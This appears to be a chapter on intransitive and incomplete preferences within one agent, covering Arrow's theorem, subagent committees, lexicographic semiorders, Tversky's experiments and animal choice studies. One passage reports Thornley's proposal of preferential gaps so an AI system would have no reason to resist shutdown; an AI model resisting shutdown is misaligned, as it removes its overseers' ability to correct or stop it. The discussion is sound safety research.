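Amartya Sen found weaker conditions that also prevent majority cycles, and Zwicker's algebra starts from his theorem. For example, there is no cycle if among any three options there is one that no drive ranks last, or one that no drive ranks first. The foraging table meets neither condition, because each place comes first once and last once. Single-peaked rankings are plausible when the options differ in one respect, such as distance, but the partners in May's study differed in three.

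### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

A vote is only one way to combine rankings, and a cleverer rule might avoid cycles without any restriction on what the drives rank. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such rule exists if it must also meet some modest conditions. Restated for drives, the conditions are:

1. The rule works for any rankings the drives might have.
2. If every drive ranks one option above another, so does the agent.
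3. The agent's ranking of two options depends only on how the drives rank those two. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a drive whose strict preferences the agent always adopts, whatever the other drives rank.

With two or more drives and at least three options, no rule that uses only the drives' rankings satisfies all four conditions and always gives the agent a complete and transitive ranking.

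The proof uses the foraging pattern. A group of drives is *decisive* if the agent ranks one option above another whenever every drive in the group does. By condition 2, all the drives together are decisive. We can split any decisive group of two or more drives into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and any drives outside the group rank them C, A, B. Both parts rank B above C and the group is decisive, so the agent also ranks B above C.

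If the agent ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part against all the other drives. If it does not, C is at least level with A. Since B is above C, transitivity puts B above A, and only the second part ranks them that way. In either case, the agent's ranking of a pair follows a smaller group against all the other drives.

A group that wins one pair like this is decisive on every pair. Suppose it wins A over C and every drive ranks C above B. The agent then ranks A above C and C above B, so it ranks A above B, however the outsiders rank A and B. By Condition 3, the same holds in every other situation with the same rankings of A and B, and repeating the step covers the remaining pairs. The decisive group is therefore smaller than before, and repeating the argument shrinks it until only one drive is left, which is a dictator.

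Each rule so far violates one of Arrow's conditions. The weighted vote can fail to produce a ranking if no weight is above half, and it has a dictator if one is. Voting on distances from the river works because it only has to handle some of the possible sets of rankings.

Another rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century, gives up independence. Each drive gives two points to its top place, one to the next and none to the last, and the animal multiplies each drive's points by its weight and adds them up. B gets 1.10, A gets 1.05 and C gets 0.85, so the animal prefers B to A and has no cycle. But if C burns down and the animal recounts with only A and B, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35. The animal now prefers A to B, although no drive ranks them differently than before. Borda's rule avoids cycles only as long as the list of options stays fixed, because recounting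 for every pair is the same as taking a majority vote.

### Why the sum escapes

The weighted sum satisfies versions of all four of Arrow's conditions. It works for any scores, and with positive weights it ranks A above B whenever every drive scores A higher. Its ranking of A and B depends only on their scores, and no single drive dictates the result as long as two or more have some weight. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem because the sum uses the sizes of the scores, which a ranking leaves out.

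Numerical scores alone do not avoid Arrow's theorem, as Sen showed in 1970. Suppose the animal's safety scores have no fixed unit, so that halving all of them would represent the same drive equally well. With the halved scores, the weighted totals are 1.875 for A, 1.575 for B and 1.50 for C, and the animal prefers A to B instead of B to A. A rule that treats the two tables as equivalent therefore cannot use the sum. Stretching and shifting a drive's scale can turn its scores for any two options into any other two numbers in the same order. If every drive's scale is free in this way, and the verdict on a pair depends only on that pair, the rule can use only the order in which each drive ranks the two options, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

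The sum needs a common unit, so that a one-point difference on safety always offsets the same difference on food. It does not need a common zero, since adding 10 to every food score adds 4 to every total and changes no preference. In a society, a common unit requires someone to compare the satisfactions of different people. An agent with several drives needs only a fixed internal exchange rate between them, which its weights provide. Walasek and Brown's argument that Arrow's theorem limits an individual's rationality therefore holds only if the mind lacks such a rate or does not use the same one throughout.

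### From majority to unanimity

An agent whose drives have no common unit can still avoid cycles among three options if it prefers one option to another only when drives with more than two thirds of the total weight agree. Each drive's own ranking is transitive, so it can support at most two of the three steps in a cycle, and the shares of weight behind the steps add up to at most 2. A cycle under this rule would need them to add up to more than 2. In the foraging example the shares are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60, which add up to exactly 2. Only the 0.75 share is above two thirds, so the animal prefers B to C and has no other preferences.

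Ruling out longer cycles requires higher quotas. A drive can support three of the four steps in a cycle of four options, so such a cycle remains possible until the quota reaches three quarters. A cycle of four need not contain a cycle of three, because the agent may leave some pairs unranked. In general, ruling out a cycle of k options requires a quota of (k − 1)/k, and only unanimity rules out cycles regardless of the number of drives and options.

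Under unanimity, the agent moves from one option to another only if no drive ranks the new option lower and at least one ranks it higher. If each drive's ranking is transitive, these moves cannot form a cycle. A drive that ranks the new option higher on one move, and never ranks the new option lower on later moves, ranks every later option above the one the agent left, so the agent cannot return to that option.

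The drawback of the unanimity rule is that it leaves many pairs unranked. In the foraging table, every move is worse on at least one drive, so the animal stays wherever it happens to be. The rule meets Arrow's conditions only because its ranking can be incomplete.

An unranked pair is different from a tie. Add a place E that scores 3 on food, 2 on safety and 2 on novelty. E is safer than A and otherwise equal, so the animal prefers E to A. If A and B were tied, the animal would also prefer E to B. But B is safer than E, and E scores higher on food, so the animal has no preference between them. Philosophers call the relation between A and B a *preferential gap*.

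Preference gaps have an odd consequence when the agent is uncertain. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two paths leads to A and which to B, and the animal does not know the result. The left path also has an extra berry at its end, worth 0.1 on food. On average the left path is slightly better for food and equal for the other drives, so no drive favors the right path, and the animal prefers the left. Yet it knows that, however the coin landed, it would have no preference between what is at the ends of the two paths. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman studies choice under uncertainty for agents whose preferences are incomplete because they care about several dimensions. One example is Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons. He develops a new theory of choice for such agents and asks whether his puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

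### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, once proposed unanimity as a general model. In an essay that he and David Lorell later revisited in *Why Not Subagents?*, he argued that any system that has incomplete preferences but can't be exploited behaves like a committee of utility-maximizing subagents. The committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it. His main example was a financial market, in which each trader can refuse a trade. The market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and past trades change that distribution, so no single utility function describes the market.

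If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are transitive but incomplete, a committee that decides by unanimous agreement can reproduce them exactly. The committee has one member for each complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers A to B, every member ranks A above B. If the agent has no preference between them, some members rank A higher and others rank B higher, so the committee has no preference either.

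Such a committee is usually much larger than necessary. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number of members the *order dimension* of the preferences. For the animal that refuses every move among A, B and C, two members are enough, one ranking them A, B, C and the other C, B, A. The animal has three drives, so the committee matches its behavior but not its internal structure. Readers of Wentworth's essay made a similar objection, that the argument depended mostly on the rule of unanimous consent and little on the subagents.

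### Whether the gaps last

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. *Why Not Subagents?* credits the new argument to a colleague, Nate, and illustrates it with two people who must share a pizza.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so if those are the only offers, they stay with mushroom. If they agreed in advance to each give up his veto, their joint preferences would be complete, in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

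The deal might be unfair to one of them if one kind of offer comes up more often than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell have each concession take effect with a set probability. Suppose that in 10 percent of cases the pair hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and in another 20 percent they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his half the time, 10 percent of cases move from mushroom to anchovy and 10 percent move from anchovy to pepperoni. They end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. David gains 2 in the first group and loses 1 in the second, while John loses 1 and gains 2, so each gains 0.1 on average.

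The order David and John agree on is also the order of a weighted sum. With equal weights, the totals are 8 for sausage, 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy, 3 for mushroom and 0 for cheese, and any weight on David between one third and two thirds gives the same ranking. Two drives with vetoes that make such a bargain end up acting as if they had a common scale.

According to Wentworth and Lorell, this kind of gain is available whenever the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The foraging animal qualifies, since it prefers E to A and ranks neither against B. If there is no such trio, the preferences already fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell call the argument intuitive but not fully rigorous, and they list several weak points. For example, the bargainers have to agree on which offers are likely, and they have to be far-sighted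 when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, disputes the second of these assumptions. He had proposed gaps as a safety measure for AI systems, because a system with no preference between courses of events that end at different times would have no reason to resist or seek being switched off. He thinks the pizza argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent refuses any immediate swap that some member dislikes. A far-sighted agent could compare whole sequences of trades and avoid any sequence that is worse than another for one member and better for none. If it held mushroom and knew it could swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it would accept the first swap and get the pepperoni without completing its preferences.

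Wentworth answered that an agent rarely knows which offers are coming. Thornley replied that it can treat an uncertain sequence as a gamble and apply the same rule. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives this position a formal basis. Under his rule, the agent drops every plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan it ranks level with a dropped one. It then chooses freely among the rest, except that it may not pick a plan that is worse than one it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that uses this rule and plans ahead never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no loop of preferences and indifferences includes a strict preference.

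One worry is that an agent following such a rule would gradually act as if its preferences were complete, since every arbitrary choice restricts the later ones. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that has no preference between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but either direction was acceptable at the start. Petersen proves that an agent that does not know what choices lie ahead fills in no gaps in its preferences if no new options appear, and that some sets of options always remain unranked if new ones do.

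These results show that an agent can keep its gaps without loss, but not that it will. Thornley accepts that an agent has no obvious reason to protect a gap, because a new preference between two unranked options would not make it choose anything it now thinks worse. He also accepts that a far-sighted designer might do better by giving a short-sighted agent complete preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or neural network training could fill the designer's role. For an animal whose drives hold vetoes, whether the gaps last then depends on how far ahead the animal plans and how often its ancestors lost food by refusing the first of two swaps.

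## Priority orders, thresholds and unevenly weighed differences

An agent that cannot put its drives on a common scale could rank them by importance instead. Suppose the animal always picks the place with more food. It considers safety only if two places have the same food score, and novelty only if they are equal on safety too. This rule is a *strict lexicographic order*, and Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, compares it to alphabetizing a list of words, where the first letter on which two words differ determines their order.

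### A strict priority order has no cycles

This rule cannot produce cycles, even though food may decide one comparison and safety the next. Suppose the animal prefers A to B and B to C, and consider the most important drive on which the three places do not all score the same. They tie on every more important drive, so those drives decide nothing. On this drive A scores at least as high as B, or the animal would have preferred B, and for the same reason B scores at least as high as C. Since the three scores are not all equal, A must score above C, so the animal prefers A to C.

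When there are only a few options, a weighted sum can reproduce the rule exactly. The scores in the foraging table are whole numbers from 1 to 3, so weights of 9, 3 and 1 on food, safety and novelty are enough. A one-point advantage on food then adds 9 to the sum, and the other two drives can offset at most 8 of that.

No weights can represent the animal's preferences if the scores can take any value on a continuous scale. However large the weight on food, some advantage in food is small enough for a large advantage in safety to outweigh it. In fact, no utility function can represent these preferences. Suppose one did, with food and safety scores that can each be any number from 0 to 1. At each level of food, the safest place would have a higher utility than the most dangerous one, with a gap between the two. The gaps for different levels of food could not overlap, because every place with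 more food would have a higher utility than every place with less. Each gap would contain a fraction, so each level of food would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

An agent can therefore lack a utility function without having a cycle.

### Adding a threshold

Few people follow a strict priority order. Price may matter most to someone buying a house, but hardly anyone would give up a much better neighborhood to save a few dollars (Manzini and Mariotti 2009, *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*). A natural fix is to let the most important drive decide only when the options differ enough on it, and otherwise to move on to the next drive. This rule, called a *lexicographic semiorder*, can produce cycles.

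In an example from Tversky, an employer compares three job applicants on intelligence and experience, which stand in for drives here. She considers intelligence far more important, but she knows the test scores are not perfectly reliable, so she ignores any difference in intelligence no greater than some amount ε.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
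| z | 4ε | 2ε |

Applicants x and y differ by exactly ε in intelligence, which does not exceed her threshold, so she turns to experience and prefers x. Applicants y and z also differ by ε in intelligence, and y has more experience, so she prefers y. But z is 2ε more intelligent than x, which is above the threshold, so she prefers z to x and her preferences form a cycle.

The proof for strict priority fails here because it relied on all three options being level on the more important drives. If A and C are each exactly equal to B, they are equal to each other, but if "level" only means "too close to matter", A can be level with B and B with C while A and C are far apart, as with the cups of coffee.

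This cycle needs only two drives, whereas a cycle under majority vote needs three. A threshold on the animal's total score created no cycle, but the employer applies a threshold to intelligence alone. When the difference in intelligence falls below that threshold, the employer ignores it and decides by experience, which may favor the other candidate.

Tversky thought that people also fall into this pattern outside the laboratory. He describes a man who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the increase seems negligible to the man. For the same reason, he adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64 and other extras, until the car costs $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car after all, because he is not willing to pay $504 for all the extras together.

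A threshold does not always cause a cycle. Suppose the animal ranks food first, safety second and novelty last, and ignores differences in food of one point or less. It then prefers B to both A and C for safety, and A to C for food, so its ranking is B, A, C. If it also ignores one-point differences in safety, it still prefers B to A and A to C. But B and C differ by only one point on food and one on safety, so it prefers C to B for novelty, which completes a cycle.

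An agent whose preferences form a cycle can still choose from the full set of options. In the procedure that Manzini and Mariotti study, the agent goes through its criteria in order and at each one discards every option that another remaining option beats by more than the threshold. The employer would discard x on intelligence, because z is 2ε ahead, and then discard z on experience. She would hire y, although she would have hired x if x and y had been the only applicants.

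### Transforming the differences

A threshold is an extreme way of treating small differences and large ones unequally. A gentler way is to let each drive's influence grow faster or more slowly than the difference itself. Tversky's *additive difference rule* covers all such cases. The agent takes the difference between two options on each drive, transforms it with a function φ that may vary from drive to drive, and adds up the results. It prefers x to y exactly when

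φ₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + φ₂[u₂(x) − u₂(y)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)] > 0.

Each φ is continuous and increasing. Reversing the sign of a difference reverses the sign of the result, so an advantage for x counts exactly as much as the same disadvantage for y. If every φ multiplies the difference by a constant, the rule is a weighted sum with those constants as fixed weights. A lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case, in which a φ is close to zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

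Suppose the foraging animal squares each difference, keeping the sign, before applying the usual weights. When it compares A with B, the signed squares are 1 for food, −4 for safety and 1 for novelty. The weighted total is 0.4 − 1.4 + 0.25 = −0.75, so it prefers B. The table gives the margins for all three comparisons, using squares and using square roots.

| Comparison | Plain differences | Squares | Square roots |
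|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −0.05 | −0.75 | +0.16 |
| B minus C | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.40 |
| C minus A | −0.20 | −1.00 | +0.03 |
| Sum round the loop | 0 | −2.00 | +0.59 |

With squares, the animal prefers B to A, A to C and C to B. With square roots, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the same cycle in the opposite direction.

Around the loop, each drive gains one point twice and loses two points once, so its unadjusted differences sum to zero. Squaring the differences makes the loss 4 while the gains total 2, so the large difference outweighs the small ones in every comparison. Taking square roots shrinks the loss to about 1.41 while the gains still total 2, so the small differences outweigh the large one. A majority vote favors small differences even more, because a loss of two points counts no more than a loss of one.

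Milder transformations produce no cycle among these three places. If the animal raises each difference to a power, it cycles among them only when the power is above about 1.58 or below about 0.58. With a power of 1.2, it ranks them B, A, C, as the weighted sum does, but it would cycle among other places. A new table can have the same circular pattern, with the gaps between scores chosen so that one step on each drive counts equally after the animal has transformed and weighted it. In every comparison, two single steps then oppose one double step, which counts for about 2.3 single ones. The double step always wins, so the animal has a cycle. The same construction works for any positive power except 1.

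### When the rule is transitive

Tversky proved that this holds for every additive difference rule, whether or not its functions are powers. His theorem has a part for each number of dimensions:

1. With three or more, the rule is transitive if and only if every φ is linear, meaning that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive constant tᵢ.
2. With two, it is transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive constant t.
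3. With one, it is always transitive.

With two dimensions, the functions can be curved, but to avoid cycles they must have the same curve apart from a change of units. An animal with only food and safety drives could square both differences and never have a cycle, but it would always make the same choices as an animal that uses a weighted sum. If φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ), an advantage of f on food beats an advantage of s on safety exactly when tf is greater than s, because φ₂ is increasing. This is a weighted sum with weight t on food and 1 on safety.

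Two different curves can produce a cycle. Suppose the animal squares differences in food but leaves differences in safety unchanged. One place scores 0 on food and 3 on safety, a second scores 1 and 1.5, and a third scores 2 and 0. The animal prefers the first place to the second and the second to the third, because each time 1.5 for safety outweighs 1 for food. But it prefers the third to the first, because 4 for food outweighs 3 for safety. Every difference counted towards every choice, which Tversky stressed because most earlier explanations of cycles relied on people switching their attention from one dimension to another.

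His proof begins with ties. If the agent is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, transitivity requires it to be indifferent between x and z. On each drive, the difference between x and z is the sum of the other two differences, so if two sets of gains and losses each balance, their sum must balance too. With two drives, if one point of food balances two points of safety, then two points of food must balance four, and half a point must balance one. Continuity extends this to every other amount, so the exchange rate is constant, which proves the second part of the theorem.

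Suppose there are three drives, and these exchange rates put them all in the same units, so that a single function φ applies to each. Gains of a on one drive and b on another balance some loss c on the third, so φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c). Balanced sets still balance when added, so c = pa + qb for some constants p and q. Setting b to zero gives φ(a) = φ(pa), so p = 1, and in the same way q = 1. Therefore φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b), and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero.

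The proof assumes that differences on each drive can take any value in an interval and that any value on one drive can occur with any value on another. The foraging table has only three places, which is why a power of 1.2 could avoid a cycle there. The proof also requires indifference to be transitive, but an agent that violates this requirement still has preference cycles. Suppose the agent is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but prefers z to x. If x becomes very slightly better and z very slightly worse, the agent prefers x to y and y to z. If the changes are small enough, it still prefers z to x, which completes a cycle.

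Given enough variety among its options, an agent that follows an additive difference rule therefore either ranks them exactly as some weighted sum would or has a preference cycle among some of them. Tversky remarked that an experimenter who did not know the form of the functions might have great difficulty identifying the cycles.

He also found a way to test whether someone follows an additive difference rule. Suppose the probability of choosing x over y rises with the rule's total. If there are at least three drives and the person's choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, the theorem implies that the rule is a weighted sum. The choices must then satisfy a stronger condition, that P(x,z) is at least as large as the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z) whenever both are at least ½. Someone whose choices meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one is therefore not following an additive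 difference rule.

### Tversky's experiments

Earlier experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky suspected that the experimenters had lacked a theory for predicting where violations would occur. He used the lexicographic semiorder to construct options over which people's preferences might cycle.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
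|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The discs of neighboring gambles looked much alike, so Tversky expected some people to choose between neighboring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

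In a preliminary session, he showed 18 Harvard undergraduates the four neighboring pairs and the pair a and e, three times each. He invited back the eight who mostly chose the higher prize between neighbors but chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight faced each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other gambles to make their earlier choices harder to remember. At the end of each session they played one of the gambles they had chosen, and the result was their only payment.

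Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity. One chose a over b in 75 percent of trials, b over c in 85 percent, c over d in 80 percent and d over e in 85 percent, but chose a over e in only 15 percent. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random choices should have produced equal numbers in each direction. His statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the students and the lexicographic semiorder for one.

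One student explained that he picked the higher prize when the chances were close and the higher chance when they were far apart. Asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles with different spacing. Thirteen met his preliminary criterion on the original set, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he made the steps in the prize smaller.

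In Tversky's second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Applicants with higher scores for intellectual ability had lower scores on the other two. Fifteen students chose mostly by the other two scores when applicants were close in intellectual ability, and by intellectual ability when they were far apart. Tversky estimated each student's threshold, built a set of five applicants around it, and tested the students again about two weeks later. On average, 30.7 percent of the triples of applicants were intransitive. Weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9 percent, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2 percent.

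This experiment is weaker evidence about how people choose without guidance. In the instructions, Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to recommending a threshold. Each student also judged each pair only three times.

Neither experiment shows how common such cycles are, because Tversky selected the people and designed the options to produce them. He did not claim otherwise, and he doubted that the students were being irrational. Comparing complicated options is hard, and a shortcut may approximate a person's real preferences very well in ordinary life. Anyone who uses one assumes that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", but Tversky designed his experiments to do so.

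### How many people cycle

Much larger samples gave different results. In the first experiment of *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007), 417 students chose among Tversky's gambles on a computer, with the chances of winning shown as numbers. Another 327 chose among the same gambles with prizes a hundred times as large. Each student saw every pair twice.

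Most students preferred the higher chance of winning, even between neighboring gambles, where Tversky's eight students had mostly preferred the higher prize. In the group with the original prizes, five students gave the predicted cyclic answers on a, c and e both times. Another five gave the opposite cycle both times, and 220 ranked the gambles e, c, a both times.

To separate real cycles from mistakes, Birnbaum and Gutierrez assumed that each person has a true preference for each pair but sometimes reports it wrongly. They estimated the error rate from how often people changed their answers when given the same choice on two occasions. If the error rate is e, a person gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 32 percent of people switch, the error rate is 20 percent. Without assuming that true preferences are transitive, they estimated that about 5 percent of the group with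 small prizes and about 1 percent of the group with large prizes had true cycles on these three gambles.

A second experiment tested the suspicion that Tversky's discs were responsible for the difference. Some people saw pie charts instead of figures, and others saw both. About 6 percent of those who saw only the charts had true cycles, compared with 1 to 2 percent of those who also saw figures. One explanation is that two similar charts look the same. A person might then score each gamble in an ordinary way but use the same chance of winning for both a and b, and choose a for its higher prize. When a is next to e, the difference in chances is obvious. The score for a would then depend on the gamble beside it, which an option score cannot do.

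The results were a serious problem for the *priority heuristic*, a lexicographic rule with thresholds that Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006 as a general account of risky choice. It predicts that most people will cycle on Tversky's gambles. In all five groups that Birnbaum and Gutierrez studied, it wrongly predicted the majority choice for seven of the ten pairs.

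Birnbaum then looked for ways to test threshold rules without having to find cycles. He offered 153 students a choice between two gambles with the same chance of a high prize. One paid $95 or else $5, and the other paid $55 or else $20. A lexicographic rule compares the gambles one attribute at a time, so the chance of the high prize, being equal for both, cannot affect the choice. But the share of students choosing the second gamble fell from 83 percent when that chance was 1 percent to 49 percent when it was 50 percent and 17 percent when it was 99 percent.

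This result is also evidence against an additive difference rule that treats probability and prize as separate dimensions, since a difference of zero in probability adds nothing to the total. We should expect the result if people multiply prizes by some function of their probability, as most theories of risky choice assume. It is therefore stronger evidence about choices between gambles than about choices between job applicants, where people need not multiply intelligence by experience.

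### Thresholds or trade-offs

If a minority of people do have cyclic preferences, they might be ignoring small differences or weighing every difference unevenly. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared these explanations in *Violations of transitive preference*, using Tversky's gamble data and four later experiments with the same gambles, adjusted for currency and inflation.

Each model describes how strongly a person prefers the gamble with the higher prize to the one with the higher chance of winning, given how many steps apart the two gambles are. In the threshold model, the strength of preference is constant up to some number of steps and then jumps to another constant. In the trade-off model, it changes by the same amount with every step. Either model produces a cycle if the person favors the higher prize when the gambles are few steps apart and the higher chance of winning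 when they are many steps apart.

The trade-off model is a straight line, but it is not linear in the sense of Tversky's theorem, because the line need not pass through zero. For the student whose choices appear above, the estimated strength of preference is 2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps). The higher prize in effect adds a fixed bonus of 2.52, however small the difference, and each step subtracts 0.98. Without the bonus, the sign would never change and there would be no cycle.

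The next table shows how often this student chose the higher prize, along with each model's predictions. Each percentage in the second column is for one pair of gambles.

| Steps apart | Student's choices | Trade-off model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 70%, 65%, 60% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 45%, 40% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

The student's preference for the higher prize weakens steadily as the gambles get further apart, which fits the trade-off model better. Ranyard and colleagues found that the trade-off model fit five of Tversky's six cyclic students better, and the threshold model fit the other one better. Across all five experiments they had data for 90 people, and a Bayesian comparison favored a cyclic model for 41. Among those 41, the evidence supported the trade-off model for 31 and the threshold model for four, and did not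 distinguish between the models for six.

This is surprising because the student who explained his method to Tversky described a threshold. It also matters for prospect theory, which could accommodate a threshold by assuming that people round off small differences before they score each gamble, but cannot accommodate people who weigh differences against one another.

Ranyard and colleagues could also predict who would cycle. In four of the experiments, they used a pretest or a separate set of choices to pick out 29 people as likely to cycle, and a cyclic model fit best for 19 of them. In two of these experiments, it fit best for only four of 31 people they had not picked out. Random errors would not carry over from one set of choices to another like this.

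Researchers still dispute the statistics of Tversky's original study. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his test, and their corrected version rejected weak stochastic transitivity for only one of the eight students. Ranyard and colleagues used newer methods and reject it for three. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that people who switch between transitive rankings could have produced most of these data.

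The figure of 41 people out of 90 is hard to reconcile with the few percent that Birnbaum and Gutierrez found. Thirteen of the 90 had passed a pretest for cyclic choices, but that accounts for only part of the gap. Birnbaum and Gutierrez also based their estimates on a, c and e, which are all at least two steps apart. One of Tversky's students preferred the higher prize only when the gambles were a single step apart. He would have looked transitive on a, c and e, although he had a cycle on c, d and e.

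He would have counted as having cycles under Tversky's looser preliminary criterion. By that standard, 27 percent of the people Birnbaum and Gutierrez recruited online and showed only pie charts had cycles, compared with 36 percent of Tversky's 36 unselected students. But a person who makes a few errors can also meet that criterion, and the online recruits judged each pair only twice.

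## Weights that change from one choice to the next

A weighted sum rules out cycles because each option has the same total in every comparison. This can hold even if the weights differ between options. Suppose the foraging animal discovered A on a hungry day and has given food extra weight for A ever since. Each place still has one total, so the animal still has a ranking. Cycles become possible when the weights vary with the pair on offer or from one occasion to the next, because A may then have a higher total when compared with B than with C.

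### Weights that follow the agent's state

Suppose the animal puts a weight of 0.6 on food and 0.2 each on safety and novelty before a meal. The totals are 2.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.6 for C, so it ranks the places A, B, C. After the meal, the weight on food falls to 0.2 and the weight on novelty rises to 0.6. The totals are then 2.4 for C, 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B, so it ranks them C, A, B.

An observer who offers A against B and B against C before the meal, and C against A after it, will record a cycle, even though the animal has a transitive ranking at every moment. The observer would find no cycle by offering all three pairs before the meal, or all three after it. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give the example of a diner who, without being irrational, prefers lamb to ice cream before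 dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later.

A trader could still take money from the animal. Suppose the animal starts with C, pays to swap C for B and then B for A while it is hungry, and pays to swap A for C once it has eaten. If it ate at A in between, its money bought a meal. But it would have done better to keep C if it never used A and could have foreseen that its hunger would pass.

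Experimenters can create this kind of record by accident. Unlike people, animals can't read a description of their options, so they have to learn by trying them, and trying a food source also feeds the animal. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested the effect of this feeding on starlings. The birds chose between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short wait, both of which gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. The researchers then looked at whether a third, clearly worse option changed the birds' preference between these two. If an agent has a fixed score for each option, its preference should stay the same.

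The third option came in two versions, and birds that trained with one ate more overall than birds that trained with the other. Schuck-Paim and colleagues first left out the third option and imitated its effect on intake with extra food. The birds favored the large meal more strongly when they had eaten less. Six birds then trained with the third option itself, and their preferences tended to shift in the same direction (p = 0.06). The experimenters found no shift in another six birds, for which they made up the difference in food. They also found no shift when they compared choices with and without the third option at the same level of intake.

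The samples are small, and the experiment tested the effect of a third option, not cycles. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that state explains every report of inconsistent animals, but they show how easily it could. In an earlier study of gray jays, one group had hoarded about 62 raisins before the critical test and the other about 25. The second group was more willing to go deep into a tube for a bigger reward. The experimenter attributed this to a bias in how jays compare options, but the jays with smaller stores may have needed the food more.

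An animal's past state can also affect its preferences. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* reviews experiments in which starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers met one food source when they needed food more and another when they needed it less. Their later preferences depended on how much they had gained from each source at the time. If an animal stores a single score for each source when it learns about it, the weights behind the scores differ between sources, but each score stays the same in every comparison. The animal may prefer a poor source it found while starving, but its preferences will not form a cycle.

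### Weights that depend on the pair

According to shard theory, a person's surroundings activate only some of their drives. The options are part of the surroundings, so an option may change the weights the agent uses to judge it. Suppose seeing a place arouses the drive it satisfies best, so that A arouses the food drive, B the safety drive and C the novelty drive. When the animal sees two of the places, it puts a weight of 0.45 on each of the two aroused drives and 0.10 on the third.

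| Places in view | Weights on food, safety, novelty | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | A 2.00, B 2.35 | B |
| B and C | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | B 2.00, C 2.35 | C |
| C and A | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | C 2.00, A 2.35 | A |

The animal prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, although it is no hungrier at the end than at the beginning. An observer who holds its state constant will still find the cycle, and a trader who offers it one alternative at a time can charge a little for every swap. If the animal saw all three places together, it would weight the drives equally and every place would score 2.

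Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, found a cycle of this kind in a worm with 302 neurons. They placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, put different chemicals at the edges and counted how many worms went to each. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were one blank and various doses of seven attractive chemicals. At certain doses the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

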